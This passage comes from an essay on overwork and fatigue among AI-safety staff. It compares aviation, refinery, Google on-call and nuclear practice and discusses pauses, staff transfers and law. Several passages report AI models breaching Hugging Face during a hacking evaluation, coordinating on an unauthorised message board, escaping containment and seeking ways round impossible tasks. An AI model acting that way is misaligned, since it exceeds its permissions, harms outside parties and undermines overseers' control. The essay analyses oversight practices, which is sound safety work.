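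Researchers found no difference in crew sleep, mental performance or reported fatigue between flights with a fatigue risk management system and flights under ordinary hour limits. Flying is already so safe that a difference in accidents would be very hard to detect. In interviews with 12 organisations that had adopted such systems, no more than six reported any particular benefit.

Sprajcer and colleagues recommend that regulators let organisations choose between following strict hour limits and gaining more flexibility by managing their risks properly. They warn that risk management systems are difficult to run where resources are scarce or the safety culture is immature. AI developers can easily afford the software and the sleep sensors, but they may find it harder to persuade staff that admitting they are too tired to work won't hurt their careers.

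### The refinery standard

The oil industry's experience shows how a fatigue programme can become a reason to permit long hours. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Petroleum Institute (an industry association) and the steelworkers' union to write a fatigue standard together. The union left in 2009, complaining that industry representatives dominated the committee. The institute published the standard, RP 755, in 2010.

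The CSB staff's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) severely criticised the standard. It was voluntary, and companies that adopted it could still treat most of its provisions as optional, including checks on staffing and on whether fatigue had contributed to accidents. It did require workers to report when they were too tired to work safely, but tired people often judge their own condition badly.

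The American Petroleum Institute's RP 755 allowed seven 12-hour days in a row (84 hours) during normal operations and 14 in a row during outages. The institute's own technical guide linked working more than 60 hours a week, or more than five 12-hour days in a row, to reduced safety. The guide argued that some flexibility was reasonable because companies would also manage fatigue in other ways. CSB staff replied that nobody had shown that those measures would compensate for the longer hours. The British safety regulator, HSE, told employers that the figures were meant to trigger further risk assessment, not to limit working time.

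According to ArentFox Schiff's *CSB Sharply Criticizes API 755 and Seeks Public Comment*, employers objected that the board was judging the standard too soon, while companies were still putting it into practice. Even a permissive limit can rule out worse schedules, such as that of the control board operator in Texas City, who had worked 29 days in a row, about twice what RP 755 would have allowed. Insurance Journal's *Petroleum Industry Revises Standard for Reducing Workers’ Fatigue* (2019) reports that a second edition aimed to tighten the limits on consecutive hours and days, including during shutdowns. Good evidence on whether the revision reduced accidents seems to be lacking.

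### Caps on incidents

Google limits the workload of its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, they should spend no more than a quarter of their time on call. If two engineers are always on call in week-long shifts, a team at a single site therefore needs at least eight people. Google prefers to split a large enough team between sites in different time zones, so that nobody has to work at night.

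The company also sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. It found that an incident takes six hours on average, because someone has to stop the immediate damage, find the cause, fix the underlying fault and write a report. Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that regularly gets five incidents in a shift, or 30 hours of work at that average. The engineers stop the immediate damage but rarely have time to find the cause, so the same faults can return.

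In extreme cases, an overloaded reliability team can "give back the pager", which means the developers who built the service answer its alerts themselves until it meets the team's standards. This gives them a strong reason to repair it. An AI developer could similarly refuse new training environments from any group with too many unresolved flags. This would relieve reviewers and make the groups creating the extra work deal with it.

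Google believes that these practices have made its services reliable and the workload sustainable, but it doesn't report a comparison with similar teams that lacked the caps. A cap on incidents is also easier to keep when most incidents come from faults that engineers can fix. An AI developer can't directly limit how often its models try to escape, but it can add staff, reduce false alarms or run fewer risky tests at once. It should not meet the cap by making its monitors less sensitive.

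OpenAI's 30-minute limit on investigating its most urgent alerts guards against slow decisions, but it doesn't cap the number of alerts a person must handle. If each alert took six hours, as an incident at Google does, a responder who received three in a 12-hour shift would end it with six hours of unfinished work.

### Second checks

American nuclear regulators chose not to apply hour limits to engineers who do calculations and design work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains why with the example of an engineer who calculates the load on an emergency generator. A tired engineer could make a mistake, but a second engineer must check the work independently and a third person must approve it. The limits therefore cover people whose mistakes could do harm more immediately.

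Much safety-critical work at an AI developer is more like the engineer's calculation than the operator's shift. By this reasoning, a developer could rely on independent checks instead of hour limits for tasks such as writing a scorer, provided that the checks are actually done and are independent.

A second reviewer catches many more faults if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If half of the faults each one misses are ones neither could have spotted, and their other misses are unrelated, about 11% get past both. Two people who have worked through the same sprint may also both be tired and keen to finish. A rested reviewer from another team, with no stake in the launch date, should catch more.

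Some checks need little judgment. Since its containment failures, Anthropic has asked outside testers to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses before an evaluation, under close human supervision and without internet access. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, 93% were among these 198. Removing or repairing impossible tasks would leave tired staff with fewer dangerous situations to notice.

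### Stopping a run or a release

A reviewer who finds a problem needs the authority to act on it. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The earlier warning would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and when an alert came in June, the people on call let the evaluation continue.

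A rule that requires a pause can make this decision easier, because tired staff don't have to argue for delay late at night. But someone must still decide whether the rule applies. OpenAI committed in its framework to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical capability without adequate safeguards. In July, the company did not answer when asked whether the models behind the breach qualified, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In August, it invoked the framework for a different model, Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

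Pausing a model's training does not necessarily give people a rest. During the pause, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, then had to decide workload by workload what could safely resume. It described this as substantial engineering work. Some of those people may have worked longer hours.

### Weeks off and transfers of staff

TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* reports that OpenAI employees had a week off in July 2025, although company leaders stayed on call. The effect of such a break on safety depends mostly on whether the workload is reduced or deadlines are extended. If eight weeks of work at 60 hours a week must still be finished by the original date, a week off raises the other seven weeks to almost 69 hours each. OpenAI does not seem to have published anything about deadlines, sleep or errors before and after the break, so the break's effect on mistakes is unknown.

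A company can also move people to where they are needed. In spring 2026, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

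This was a better design than asking the security team to work harder, because it added people and reduced the flow of new products they would have to protect. Under the exit criteria, teams also finished when they had done the work rather than on a set date. The freeze on training environments had a similar advantage.

Anthropic reports improvements such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, but it has not reported whether staff worked fewer hours or made fewer mistakes. The effort also missed outside evaluations, where the containment failures occurred. Extra staff can't fix a problem that nobody has assigned to them, and engineers new to security may need help from the people they are meant to relieve.

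Companies use the same tool to compete. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Staff had to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal. If managers consider checking old training environments a lower priority, such a transfer could make latent errors more likely.

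### Outside evaluators and the law

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluation group METR had access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. People who work inside a company for months can learn things that a final test report leaves out, such as which checks staff skip before a launch. Neither company announced a limit on hours or a guaranteed testing period as part of these arrangements. If the agreed scope allows, the evaluators could still help by asking for work schedules whenever they investigate an error.

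Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act limits working hours or sets a minimum time for testing. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

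An exhausted tester in California would therefore need good reason to believe that the developer's conduct was creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, and a complaint about long weeks would not be enough. Incident reports could eventually help researchers study fatigue, but SB 53 does not require companies to include how long the staff involved had been working. Many of the mistakes developers have disclosed, such as leaked source code, probably do not count as critical safety incidents anyway.

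The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing schedules. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise to give the people who manage severe risks adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture in which staff can challenge decisions and have no incentive to take excessive risks. They also promise evaluation teams adequate time. The code's drafters suggested at least 20 working days as a guide for most evaluations.

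Four working weeks would be a large improvement on the week or so that OpenAI gave the testers of GPT-4o. But the figure is guidance, not a fixed minimum, and the code does not limit testers' hours during those weeks. Ordinary working-time rules, with all their exceptions, would apply in Europe, but most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States.

After the Hugging Face breach, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for regular mandatory safety testing by independent organisations and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Mandatory testing would strengthen outside evaluators' position when they ask for more time, but it would do little about fatigue if the law let developers set the deadlines.

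### Slowing the race itself

None of these remedies removes the competition between developers. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, meant to prevent a race to the bottom. In August 2026 it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Sam Altman dismissed a 2023 letter calling for a pause as missing most of the technical nuance, but in July 2026 he said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", Forkast reports.

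In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

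Such limits could shorten sprints, since companies would gain less from reaching a new level of capability a week before a rival. They could also shift the race to safety work. If the first company to prove its safeguards adequate could pass the next limit alone, its safety staff might face the tightest deadline in the company.

A shared minimum testing window would address schedules more directly. For example, every developer might have to wait 20 working days between finishing a model and releasing it. When training ended, the developer could give an outside evaluator a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that the evaluator could later confirm that the released model was the same one. Developers would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and they might argue that many larger changes qualified. Managers could also fill the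 window with other work, so the rule would do more to protect testing time than sleep.

The usual objection to slowing down is that a careful developer falls behind its competitors. A company that paused alone for 20 working days would lose about a month, but a rule that applied to every company would leave their order largely unchanged. Limits on hours should slow a developer less than pauses would, if Pencavel's finding that factory output hardly rose beyond 60 hours a week holds even roughly for research. A developer could probably cut its 90-hour weeks to 60 hours without losing a third of its progress.

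Rivals abroad make a general slowdown harder. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. This is a serious objection to a long halt by American companies alone, but a much weaker one to a few weeks of testing, unless the Chinese developers are only weeks behind. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks voluntary measures don't go far enough. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), he argued that a temporary pause by one company would not keep humans in charge, and that governments should stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

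Competition law is a further obstacle. Rivals that agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy, which American antitrust law may forbid even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

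AI developers might still defend a narrow agreement on safety standards, particularly if it left them free to compete on everything else. But they would take a legal risk, and an agreement between employers to cap working hours could carry a similar one. Each company can set its own cap without consulting anyone. Legislation would be a legally safer way to set a shared testing window than a private agreement, and it would also bind developers that refused to join.
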